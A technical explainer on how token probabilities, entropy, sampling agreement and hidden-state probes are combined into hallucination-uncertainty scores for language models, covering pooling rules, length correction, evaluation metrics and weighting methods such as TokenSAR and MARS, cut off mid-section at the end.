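# Where to read uncertainty in a generated answer, and how to combine it

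## Uncertainty signals and the choices behind an answer's score

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answers can be fluent but wrong, and researchers call a false or unsupported statement in the output a hallucination. Uncertainty quantification is a group of methods for detecting hallucinations from the model's own behaviour, without looking anything up. Each method gives the text a score, and a high score means the text may contain a hallucination.

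Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and the usual benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance, so models guess where they are uncertain. If that is right, errors should be more common where the model's probabilities are spread across many options. But those probabilities apply to single words or parts of words, whereas a user wants to know whether the answer is wrong, or which part of it is. Turning word probabilities into a score for an answer or part of it takes several decisions, and a poor one can hide a signal that the probabilities contain.

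### What there is to read

A model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then adds one token to the text, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling). An answer of forty tokens therefore has forty probability distributions, each of which depends on the tokens before it.

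The simplest signal is the probability of the token the model wrote. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, the token log-probability, and the negative of that is the token's surprise. Token entropy looks at the whole distribution instead. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, write it as

$$H_t = -\sum_{w} p_t(w)\,\log p_t(w),$$

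where the sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary and $p_t(w)$ is the probability of $w$ at position $t$. Entropy is the average surprise to expect before the model picks a token; surprise belongs to the token it picked.

The entropy at a position can differ from the surprise of the token written there. *LLMbench* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing models' outputs side by side, gives an example from the 26th token of two responses to the same prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an entropy of 2.315 bits there and wrote a token with a probability of 11.76%, a surprise of about 3.1 bits, so the token was less likely than the average draw. GPT-4o had an entropy of 1.567 bits at the same position and wrote a token with a probability of 49.27%, a surprise of about 1 bit.

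The model computes hidden states before it produces each distribution. A hidden state is the vector of numbers at one layer and one token position. People can't interpret these vectors by reading them, but a small classifier called a probe can learn to predict from them whether the text is correct, if it is trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

The signals available to a user depend on who runs the model. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) call a method white-box if it needs hidden states, which requires running the model on one's own machines. A gray-box method needs token probabilities, and a black-box method needs only text. Commercial providers have been restricting access to token probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), OpenAI's interface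 returned up to 20 top tokens per position for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but only 5 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini provided log-probabilities in version 2.5 Pro but not in 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude never provided them. Sources conflict on GPT-5.4, which *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) lists, along with GPT-5.6, among models that expose no token probabilities. Even with five tokens, entropy is hard to estimate well because it is calculated over the whole vocabulary.

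Agreement among repeated samples can be used under all of these restrictions. Measuring it means asking the same question several times with sampling switched on and checking whether the answers match. This check is difficult. Word overlap, for instance, gives the contradictory answers "Hartford is the capital" and "Hartford is not the capital" a similarity of 0.8, since they share four of five distinct words. Semantic entropy, a widely used method, groups the samples by meaning. Two answers go into the same cluster if a language-inference model classifies each as implying the other, and the score is the entropy over the clusters. If eight of ten samples name Hartford and two name New Haven, the entropy computed from these counts is 0.72 bits; if all ten name Hartford, it is zero. The published method weights clusters by the probability of their answers, but counting needs only text, as does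 SelfCheckGPT, another sampling-based method.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) argues for sampling because many strings of words can express the same meaning, so a token's probability mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the fact. But sampling multiplies the computation needed for each answer, and Kang and colleagues point out that a low sampling temperature (a setting that favours the most probable tokens) makes the samples agree whatever the model has learned about the subject.

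### Three choices in one sentence

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". The table splits this text into words and treats each one as a token. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Tokens | Role in the answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The, of, is, the comma, an | boilerplate | 0.98 each |
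| capital, Connecticut | repeat the question | 0.98 each |
| Hartford | exact answer token | 0.30 |
| iconic | description | 0.05 |
| city | description | 0.98 |

Boilerplate tokens can be changed without altering what the answer asserts. Changing an exact answer token would alter whether the answer is correct, and this answer has one such token. The words repeated from the question carry meaning but give the user no new information. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) similarly distinguishes tokens with core information from tokens with peripheral detail, in both questions and answers. The sentence also contains two claims, which are short statements that can be checked separately. The first is that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut, and the second is that Hartford is an iconic city. The second can hardly be checked, which is a common problem with real text.

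A probe reads a hidden state at a chosen position, commonly the last token of the answer or the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Orgad and colleagues trained probes at every position and found that the signal was strong right after the prompt, weakened as the text went on, and peaked at the exact answer tokens. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) reports a stronger signal at the first token of a false passage than at the tokens after it. This is likely because a wrong first token makes the tokens after it highly probable, a mechanism Shorinwa and colleagues describe. For example, once a model has wrongly written "New", "Haven" is very likely to follow.

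An uncertainty score can apply to a token, a span such as a name, a sentence, a claim or the whole response. The choice makes little difference for a one-line answer. Kang and colleagues argue that a single score is undesirable for a question like "Who is George Orwell?", because the reply makes many claims and some may be true while others are false.

Pooling combines many scores into a single response score, and the same output can score very differently depending on the method. If the unit is the whole sentence, there are ten token probabilities to combine. Averaging the surprises and converting the result back into a probability gives 0.65, which looks fairly safe because eight near-certain tokens dilute the doubt about Hartford. Taking the least probable token gives 0.05, which looks alarming. But that token is "iconic", and dozens of other adjectives would have worked equally well.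 Using only the probability of Hartford gives 0.30.

The choices also constrain each other. Someone who scores only the claim about the capital, and reads uncertainty only at the token "Hartford", has a single value and so doesn't need to choose a pooling method.

### How studies compare methods

Most studies judge a method by AUROC, the probability that a wrong item gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. For example, if three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and three correct answers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, there are nine pairs of a wrong and a correct answer. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.6 each score higher than all three correct ones, and the wrong answer at 0.2 scores higher only than the one at 0.1. Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking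 gives 1.

AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it. It also depends on who or what graded the answers. If a grader favours answers of a certain length, any uncertainty score that tracks length will look better than it is. For this reason, Althoubi (2026) grades answers by exact match only in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*.

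Other measures appear often enough to need a definition:

- **Precision-recall area.** For a study that hunts errors, precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong and recall is the share of wrong items that the method flags; the area summarises the trade-off over all thresholds. Kang and colleagues describe it with correct answers as the target instead, and the two versions are not comparable.
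- **Prediction-rejection ratio (PRR).** Discard answers from the most uncertain down and track the quality of the rest. PRR is the method's gain over random discarding, divided by the gain of a perfect ordering, so 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect.
- **Calibration error.** Sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. A method that says 0.9 and is right 60% of the time has a gap of 0.3 in that bin, even if its ranking is flawless.
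- **Correlation with the share of correct claims.** A long response may get seven of ten claims right, which leaves no simple right-or-wrong label. Studies then ask how closely the response score follows that share across many responses.

### Uncertain is not the same as wrong

All of these signals describe the model's distribution over texts, but whether a statement is true depends on how it relates to the world. A model can therefore assign high probability to a false statement or low probability to a true one.

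A model with perfect knowledge still has many good options when asked to name an animal that lives in the desert. If $N$ answers are equally good and share the probability equally, each has probability $1/N$ and a surprise of $\log N$, so the uncertainty score rises with every valid alternative. *Why Don't You Know?* tested this with 539 sets of matched questions on five models. When the question allowed several answers, the average PRR of semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429, and that of mean token entropy fell from 0.593 to 0.405. All 16 methods did worse on average, though some improved slightly on two of the models. Ambiguous questions caused the reverse problem. The models settled on one reading and answered it consistently, so uncertainty was low when the right response was to ask what the user meant.

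Confident errors do more damage because no certainty threshold filters them out. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) picked questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put them in a slightly different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Between 10% and 40% of the resulting wrong answers were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Because the questions were selected this way, the rate applies to errors on facts the model could otherwise produce and may not hold for errors in general.

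Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, appears to make confident errors much more common. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. Confident errors, those with an average token probability of 0.95 or more, became 10 to 35 times as frequent. A drop in accuracy explains little of this increase. In Qwen3-8B, total errors rose from about 12,000 to about 13,800, while confident errors rose from 50 to 1,768. The chat format accounts for part of the increase, but even without it, the post-trained models in three model families made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the versions before post-training.

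Resampling does not reliably expose confident errors. In the same study, 68% of the post-trained models' confident errors came back identically when the researchers drew further samples. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on financial questions with eight resamples each, and 19% of Qwen3-8B's answers were unanimous and wrong, against 14% for Gemma-2-9B and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B was also the most accurate of the three. On a second, easier set, the range was 4% to 7%. Models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer may be more prone to repeating the same wrong answer. Althoubi switched that reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models, and with it on, two independently drawn wrong answers to a question matched more often in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

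Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared how well uncertainty signals detect errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples and errors that varied. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones. This drop nearly follows from the definition of semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between samples. The results for signals that do not rely on agreement are more informative. Token probability fell from 0.82 to 0.63, and a probe on hidden states fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

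Pooling token probabilities cannot recover information they lack. Suppose a model writes "New Haven" instead of "Hartford" and gives every token in the sentence a probability of 0.97. The minimum, the maximum and any weighted average are then also 0.97, so the false sentence gets the same score as a true one. The missing information has to come from elsewhere. Tan and colleagues took it from a second model, reasoning that different models seldom repeat the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states raised the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

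## Pooling token probabilities over the whole answer

When an error does leave a trace in the token probabilities, the simplest way to look for it is to apply a fixed rule, which is a pooling formula that needs no training and ignores what the tokens mean. Fixed rules need only one answer from the model, and most need only the probability of each token in it. They add almost no computation, so studies of more elaborate methods commonly use them as a baseline.

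### The rules and what they assume

Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens, and the token at position $t$ has probability $p_t$ and surprise $s_t = -\log p_t$. Logarithms in this section are natural, so a token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69.

The sum rule adds up the surprises:

$$\text{sum} = \sum_{t=1}^{L} s_t = -\log\,(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_L).$$

The product in brackets is the sequence probability, the chance that the model would generate exactly this text by sampling. Some papers use 1 minus the sequence probability as the score, which ranks answers the same way. The sum suits answers that a single wrong token would spoil. If each $p_t$ were the chance that its token is right, given that the earlier ones are, the product would be the chance that the whole answer is right.

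Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the mean surprise:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} s_t, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{mean}}.$$

Perplexity is the mean on an exponential scale, as Kang and colleagues note, so the two always have the same AUROC. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. Using the mean assumes that the model assigns lower probabilities to its tokens throughout a wrong answer than throughout a right one.

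Mean entropy rests on the same assumption but uses the entropy $H_t$ of the whole distribution at each position:

$$\text{mean entropy} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} H_t.$$

The maximum rule discards everything except the least probable token:

$$\text{maximum} = \max_t s_t = -\log \min_t p_t.$$

Scoring an answer by its most surprising token works if the error is in one token and no correct token in other answers is more surprising. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which applies maximum and mean token scores to models that control robots, describes the maximum as worst-case uncertainty and the mean as a smoother estimate.

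A compromise is to average the $k$ largest surprises, where $T_k$ is the set of positions at which they occur:

$$\text{top-}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in T_k} s_t.$$

With $k=1$ this is the maximum, and with $k=L$ it is the mean. The rule works best when $k$ is close to the number of tokens the error affects, which nobody knows in advance. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses the name differently. Its TopK score averages the entropy of the $k$ candidate tokens that an interface returns at each position, then adds a term for how much the mean log-probability varies between samples.

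### Two answers that the rules confuse

The table compares two invented answers of 100 tokens each. Answer A is wrong because of one date. The model gave the date a probability of 0.10 and every other token 0.95. Answer B is correct. Its first five tokens are an introductory phrase that the model could have worded in many ways, so each has a probability of 0.50. The other 95 tokens have 0.95. The last column shows B with one of its opening tokens changed to an unusual word with a probability of 0.05.

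| Rule | A (wrong) | B (correct) | B with an unusual opening word (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7.38 | 8.34 | 10.64 |
| Mean | 0.074 | 0.083 | 0.106 |
| Maximum | 2.30 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Top-3 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.46 |
| Top-5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.15 |

A good rule would give A the highest score in its row. The mean scores B above A, and so does the sum, because the answers are equally long. The maximum scores A well above B. Averaging the three largest surprises also ranks A above B, but averaging the five largest does not, because it combines the date with four ordinary tokens.

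The mean fails here because two problems combine. The first is dilution. If all 100 tokens had a probability of 0.95, the mean would be 0.051, and the wrong date raises it by only 0.023. Dilution alone would not put the answers in the wrong order, since A would still score above a correct answer with no doubtful tokens, but the margin is so small that a little noise can reverse the order.

The noise comes from the model's freedom to word an answer in different ways. B's opening phrase raises its mean by 0.032, although the model was uncertain there about how to begin, not about what was true. The maximum avoids dilution, but this noise affects it in full. One unusual word in the opening gives B a maximum of 3.00, compared with 2.30 for A, and longer answers have more chances to contain such a word.

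In the last column, no choice of $k$ scores the wrong answer, A, above the correct one, the altered B. If the surprises in each answer are sorted from largest to smallest, the altered B is at least as high as A at every position: 3.00 against 2.30, then 0.69 against 0.05 in the next four positions, and equal values after that. So any rule that ignores which token has which surprise, and never falls when a surprise rises, must score the correct answer at least as high as the wrong one. Telling the two apart requires information about the role each token plays in the sentence.

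Dilution also affects detectors that pool hidden states. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cites this as a reason to take the maximum of each vector component across tokens instead of the average. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), the maximum beat the average in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Those detectors learn what to extract from each token before pooling, so their maximum may be less noisy than the maximum of raw probabilities.

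### Average and maximum in real sentences

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compared the average and maximum of token surprise and of token entropy on text that a model had written. The paper is better known for its sampling method, but these four rules became standard baselines, and *HD-NDEs* (2025) still used all of them. The researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. They labelled 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33% partly false and 40% entirely made up.

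The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, for three tasks. For the third, the researchers removed passages that were entirely made up and counted only entirely made-up sentences as targets.

| Rule | Find sentences with any error | Find accurate sentences | Find made-up sentences in the remaining passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 73.0 | 27.0 | 29.7 |
| Average surprise | 83.2 | 54.0 | 38.9 |
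| Maximum surprise | 87.5 | 50.5 | 35.9 |
| Average entropy | 80.7 | 52.1 | 37.1 |
| Maximum entropy | 85.8 | 50.3 | 32.4 |

The maximum was better at finding errors, and the average was better at finding accurate sentences. Both tasks use the same sentences and labels, but the better method can differ because precision-recall area depends heavily on the items at the top of the list. A very improbable token was good evidence that a sentence contained an error, while the absence of one was weaker evidence that a sentence was accurate. The model's confidence throughout a sentence was more useful for identifying accurate ones.

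The third task probably favours the average because it counts partly false sentences as negatives, along with accurate ones. A single wrong date in a partly false sentence can produce a high maximum, which is then scored as a false alarm. An entirely made-up sentence is more likely to have doubtful tokens throughout, which raises the average.

The researchers also scored whole passages, which averaged 185 tokens. For the average rules, they averaged over all the tokens in the passage. For the maximum rules, they took the maximum in each sentence and then averaged those maximums, so one strange word could affect only its own sentence's share of the score. The two approaches did about equally well, with a correlation with human ratings of 0.57 for average surprise and 0.58 for maximum surprise.

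Another of their experiments shows how much noise from wording can distort the scores. To help users who cannot see the writing model's probabilities, Manakul and colleagues had LLaMA-30B compute probabilities for GPT-3's passages instead. The correlation with human ratings fell to 0.22 for average surprise and was −0.23 for maximum surprise, which means that passages with more errors tended to get lower maximum scores. They suggest that models differ in style, so even a common word can be improbable to a model that would have phrased the sentence differently. The maximum then mostly reflects differences in phrasing.

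Taking the maximum worked much better with a signal that depended less on phrasing. The researchers sampled 20 more passages for each prompt, counted how often each word appeared across them, and scored a sentence by its rarest word. The correlation was 0.65, higher than for any rule based on GPT-3's own probabilities. A word can still be rare among the samples just because the model could have phrased the sentence differently, but a name or date that changes every time will also be rare.

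### Surprise or entropy

The gap between surprise and entropy at a position depends on the alternatives to the written token. If a model samples a token with probability 0.10, the surprise is 2.30 whatever the alternatives were. If a single alternative had the remaining 0.90, the entropy is only 0.33. If nine alternatives had 0.10 each, the entropy is 2.30. Greedy decoding always writes the most probable token, so only cases like the second can occur.

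Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, argue that surprise is a better signal for errors than entropy. In their view, entropy relates to the chance of an error at a position, while the probability of the written token relates to the chance that that token is wrong. They tested both measures on translation and speech recognition, averaging the probabilities of several models trained from different random starting points. For English-to-German translation, mean surprise had a PRR of 0.458 and mean entropy 0.281. The gap was smaller for speech recognition on clean recordings, where mean surprise had a PRR of 0.659 and mean entropy 0.612. Their explanation is that a sentence has many valid translations but only one correct transcript, so the probabilities of unwritten tokens add more irrelevant information in translation.

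Later results on translation point the other way. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025), mean entropy beat mean surprise on all eight translation sets for Llama 3.1 8B, although only by 0.01 to 0.06 PRR. Unlike Malinin and Gales, *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* tested single general-purpose language models. It also graded translations with COMET, a trained model that estimates translation quality, whereas Malinin and Gales measured word overlap with a reference translation. Word-overlap grading may have favoured surprise, because a valid but unusual wording both lowers the overlap and raises the surprise.

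In the *SelfCheckGPT* experiment, surprise did better than entropy when both came from GPT-3, whose interface returned only five candidate tokens per position. Entropy did better when both came from LLaMA-30B, a substitute model that gave probabilities for its full vocabulary. Entropy may have done worse with GPT-3 because the list of candidates was incomplete. The switch of models could also explain the reversal, because entropy does not depend directly on the probability LLaMA assigned to the word GPT-3 chose.

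### Why length distorts the sum and the mean

A token's surprise is never negative, so the sum can only grow as an answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.36 and a 100-token answer has one of 0.006, although no token in the longer answer is more doubtful. If the long answer is correct and one token in the short answer is wrong, with a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.95, the sums are 5.13 for the long answer and 3.28 for the short one. The sum therefore wrongly ranks the correct answer as more uncertain.

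Later papers usually credit the standard remedy to Malinin and Gales, who divided all their measures by length so that sentences of different lengths could be compared. In terms of probabilities, this means raising the sequence probability to the power $1/L$:

$$(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_L)^{1/L} = e^{-\text{mean}}.$$

*MARS* (2024) points out that length normalisation gives every token equal weight and that the resulting scores no longer form a probability distribution. For example, if a model can write only four answers, each two tokens long with a probability of 0.25, their normalised scores are 0.5 each and add up to 2. This does not matter for ranking answers, but some sampling methods use the normalised scores in formulas that require probabilities.

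Dividing by length can also over-correct, because tokens that add no surprise don't increase the sum, and the number of doubtful tokens often grows more slowly than the answer does. If the wrong date from answer A is surrounded by tokens with probability 0.95, the mean surprise is 0.28 in a 10-token answer, 0.074 in a 100-token answer, and 0.057 in a 400-token answer. A correct 10-token answer with one token at 0.50, where other wordings would also fit, has a mean of 0.115, so it looks more doubtful than the wrong 100-token answer just because it is short.

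*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* measured this effect by fitting straight lines to uncertainty scores against output length, on up to 2,000 examples per dataset. A positive slope in the table means the value rises with length. Quality is the COMET score for translations, agreement with the source article for summaries, and accuracy for maths problems. All values are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Sum | Mean | Mean entropy | Quality |
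|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-to-English translation | 0.45 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.28 | 0.06 |
| Maths problems | 0.42 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.28 |

For translation, dividing by length removed most of the trend and left a small one in the opposite direction. For summaries, it replaced a moderate upward trend with a steeper downward one. Longer solutions to the maths problems were wrong more often, so a good uncertainty score should rise with length there. The sum rose, but the mean and mean entropy fell.

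### Correcting for length by regression

Vashurin and colleagues propose fitting the length trend and subtracting it. For an uncertainty score $u$ and an answer of length $L$, the correction is

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha L + \beta),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from a straight-line fit on earlier outputs. The corrected score shows whether an answer is more or less doubtful than is usual for its length. Suppose the usual mean surprise is 0.16 for 20-token answers and 0.08 for 100-token answers. A short answer with a mean of 0.14 then scores −0.02 and a long one with 0.10 scores +0.02, so the long answer moves ahead of the short one.

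This version needs no labels, but it also removes any real link between length and quality from the uncertainty score. For summaries and maths problems, the researchers therefore fitted a second line that predicts quality from length, and subtracted the predicted quality as well. If long solutions tend to be wrong, their predicted quality is low and their uncertainty ends up higher. Fitting that line requires graded examples, and someone must first decide whether quality depends on length for the task. The researchers treated translation quality as independent of length, although the COMET score fell noticeably as translations got longer in one of the eight sets (German to English from 2019).

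The sum benefited most on translation. On Finnish to English, its PRR for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.19 to 0.47, so the effect of length had been lowering its PRR by more than half. The mean's PRR stayed at 0.52 on the same set. Over all translation sets and three models, with COMET as the quality measure, PRR rose by an average of 0.09 for the sum, 0.05 for the mean and 0.08 for mean entropy.

On maths problems the pattern reversed. Llama's PRR rose from 0.30 to 0.38 for the mean and from 0.34 to 0.40 for mean entropy, but only from 0.32 to 0.33 for the sum. This fits the slopes above, because the sum already rose with length, as it should, while the other two rules moved in the wrong direction. On summaries, PRR changed little under any rule. Curved fits did not help consistently. For the mean and mean entropy, a quadratic fit often did worse than the straight line, and a cubic fit did about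 as well.

A length correction cannot change the order of answers A and B, because both have 100 tokens and the formula subtracts the same amount from each. Dilution can make answers of different lengths hard to compare, but it also weakens the signal within a single answer, and the regression does not correct this weakening.

### How the rules do on longer outputs

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) make the broadest comparison by length in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. They ran two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, on seven datasets covering questions, maths, translation and summaries, then split the outputs by number of characters into seven groups of about equal size. The values are PRR, and the last column shows a sampling method that measures how far repeated answers imply one another.

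| Output length in characters | Sum | Mean | Mean entropy | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

All three fixed rules lost most of their power as outputs got longer, but the sampling method did not. The sum and the mean performed equally on outputs of one or two characters because most of these are single tokens, for which the two rules are identical. The sum often did better than the mean on mid-length outputs, where dividing by length should help, and it led by 0.13 on outputs of 86 to 138 characters. The researchers conclude that the sum is a strong baseline that evaluations should include.

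The mix of tasks also changes from row to row, because reference answers averaged 3 to 4 tokens in the question sets, about 30 in the translations and summaries, and 129 in the maths problems. Some of the decline may come from maths and summaries being harder to judge from token probabilities at any length. The longest outputs had about 1,000 characters, roughly a long paragraph, which is short compared with what people now ask models to write.

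The results on summaries also show how much can depend on the grading. LM-Polygraph found that most methods based on token probabilities were close to random or worse on a set of BBC news articles, while sampling methods did best. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* used the same set with other models and found nearly the opposite: the sum, mean and mean entropy had PRRs of 0.33 to 0.37, and no uncorrected sampling method exceeded 0.09. LM-Polygraph compared each summary with a reference summary, whereas *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* checked it against the article. A summary can be faithful to the article and still emphasise something different from the reference, so the two tests do not count the same outputs as errors.

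Kang and colleagues tested biographies, which contain many separate facts. They did not include the plain sum, mean or mean entropy. The closest method they tested was MARS, a weighted mean that emphasises the tokens that answer the question. With Llama-3 8B, its AUROC was 0.76 on trivia questions and 0.66 on biographies. Sampling methods also did worse on biographies, with semantic entropy dropping from 0.80 to 0.68. All 15 methods scored between 0.64 and 0.70 on biographies, against 0.52 to 0.86 on trivia. The advantage of sampling on long outputs was therefore much smaller in this comparison than in LM-Polygraph.

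The same rules can also be applied to part of an answer. Vashurin and colleagues had models write biographies of 100 people, split the biographies into claims, and pooled only the tokens belonging to each claim. GPT-4 judged which claims were true. For English biographies by Mistral 7B, the AUROC was 0.65 for the sum, 0.62 for the mean and 0.64 for maximum entropy. For Russian biographies by another model, the sum reached 0.59, while the mean and maximum entropy were slightly worse than chance, at 0.48 and 0.49. Pooling over a single claim reduces dilution, but its tokens still include connectives and words that the model could have chosen differently.

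## Discounting tokens that carry no factual content

Fixed rules could not separate the two 100-token answers because they ignore what each token does in the sentence. One remedy is to keep every token but give it a weight $w_t$ that reflects its role:

$$\text{weighted surprise} = \sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t\,s_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t = 1.$$

The mean surprise is the case of such a score where every weight is $1/L$. Ideally, boilerplate tokens would get weights near zero. Other methods keep the weights equal and correct each token's score, so that a comma doesn't look doubtful just because a full stop would also have fitted. None of these methods needs answers marked right or wrong.

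### Weighting a token by what its removal changes

Duan, Cheng and colleagues looked for the tokens that matter by deleting them one at a time. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, give the example of a model that answers "density of an object" when asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume. Only "density" answers the question, but a word like "of" can still have a very high surprise. Their method, TokenSAR, works in four steps:

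1. Delete one token from the answer. A small sentence-similarity model then compares the question and full answer with the question and shortened answer, and returns a similarity between 0 and 1.
2. Subtract the similarity from 1 to get the token's relevance, $r_t$. A token whose deletion changes the meaning a lot has a high relevance.
3. Repeat for every token, then divide each relevance by the total, so that $w_t = r_t / \sum_j r_j$.
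4. Multiply each token's surprise by its weight and add up the results.

The table applies this to two invented answers. A model asked for the capital of Connecticut correctly writes "That would be Hartford." Asked for the capital of Vermont, it incorrectly writes "That would be Burlington." Each city name counts as one token, and the similarities are the same for both answers.

| Token | Similarity after deletion | Relevance | Weight | Probability in the Hartford answer | Probability in the Burlington answer |
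|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| would | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| be | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| city name | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| full stop | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The mean surprise is 0.51 for the Hartford answer and 0.31 for the Burlington answer, so the correct answer, Hartford, looks more doubtful. TokenSAR reverses the order. Most of the Hartford answer's surprise comes from "That" and "would", which TokenSAR gives little weight, so its score falls to 0.19. The Burlington answer's score rises to 0.98 because the doubtful city name has 80% of the weight.

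*MARS* more narrowly measures how much each phrase contributes to answering the question correctly. It uses an answer-grading model, which takes a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the candidate is correct. The reference is the generated answer, and the candidate is the same answer with one phrase masked. If masking "Hartford" lowers the grade to 0.1, the phrase gets a coefficient of 0.9.

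A softmax then turns the coefficients into importances $u_t$ that add up to 1. To do this, it divides each coefficient by a temperature, exponentiates the result and divides by the total. MARS uses a temperature of 0.01, which is so low that a phrase with a lead of 0.05 gets about 150 times the importance of its rival. In practice, one phrase often takes nearly everything. The final weight mixes importance with the ordinary mean:

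$$w_t = \frac{1}{2L} + \frac{u_t}{2}.$$

If the city name has all the importance, the Hartford answer scores 0.31 and the Burlington answer 0.76. The answers are in the right order, but the gap is smaller than with TokenSAR because half of the score is still the mean, which includes the surprise of "That" and "would".

MARS masks whole phrases because the tokens of a name depend on each other. For example, masking only "William" in "Hamlet is written by William Shakespeare" leaves an answer that is still clearly correct. MARS then divides each phrase's importance equally among its tokens. Running the grader once per phrase would be slow, so the researchers trained a single 110-million-parameter model to find the phrases and predict their importance in one pass.

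### Correcting the token's own score

A token can be improbable because the model had several ways to say the same thing. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding the probabilities of tokens that mean the same thing. If a model writes "TV" with a probability of 0.45 and "television" had a probability of 0.40, the merged probability is 0.85, and the surprisal (negative natural log of the probability) falls from 0.80 to 0.16.

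Cao and colleagues' method groups the whole vocabulary into 16,000 clusters in advance, using the vectors the model stores for its tokens. At each position, it adds up the probabilities of the tokens in the written token's cluster. It also adds the probability of any token that begins the text that follows, so "tele" counts towards "television" however the model splits the word. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the product of these sums. The method leaves function words out of the clusters, and it also leaves out numerals because two numbers with similar vectors are still different numbers. The clusters ignore context, so a word with two meanings can end up with the wrong neighbours, although the model will usually give the unsuitable ones a low probability.

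Merging synonyms does not help with a comma, because the alternatives to it have different meanings. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called LogTokU for this case. It uses logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each token before a softmax converts them into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits. Logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 30 and 28. Ma and colleagues argue that the higher pair reflects more evidence from training. If so, a low probability with high logits would mean that the model has learned several good continuations, whereas a low probability with low logits would mean that it lacks knowledge.

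LogTokU takes the $N$ largest logits at a position, $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N$, with sum $\alpha_0$. It treats them as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible probability distributions, and computes two quantities:

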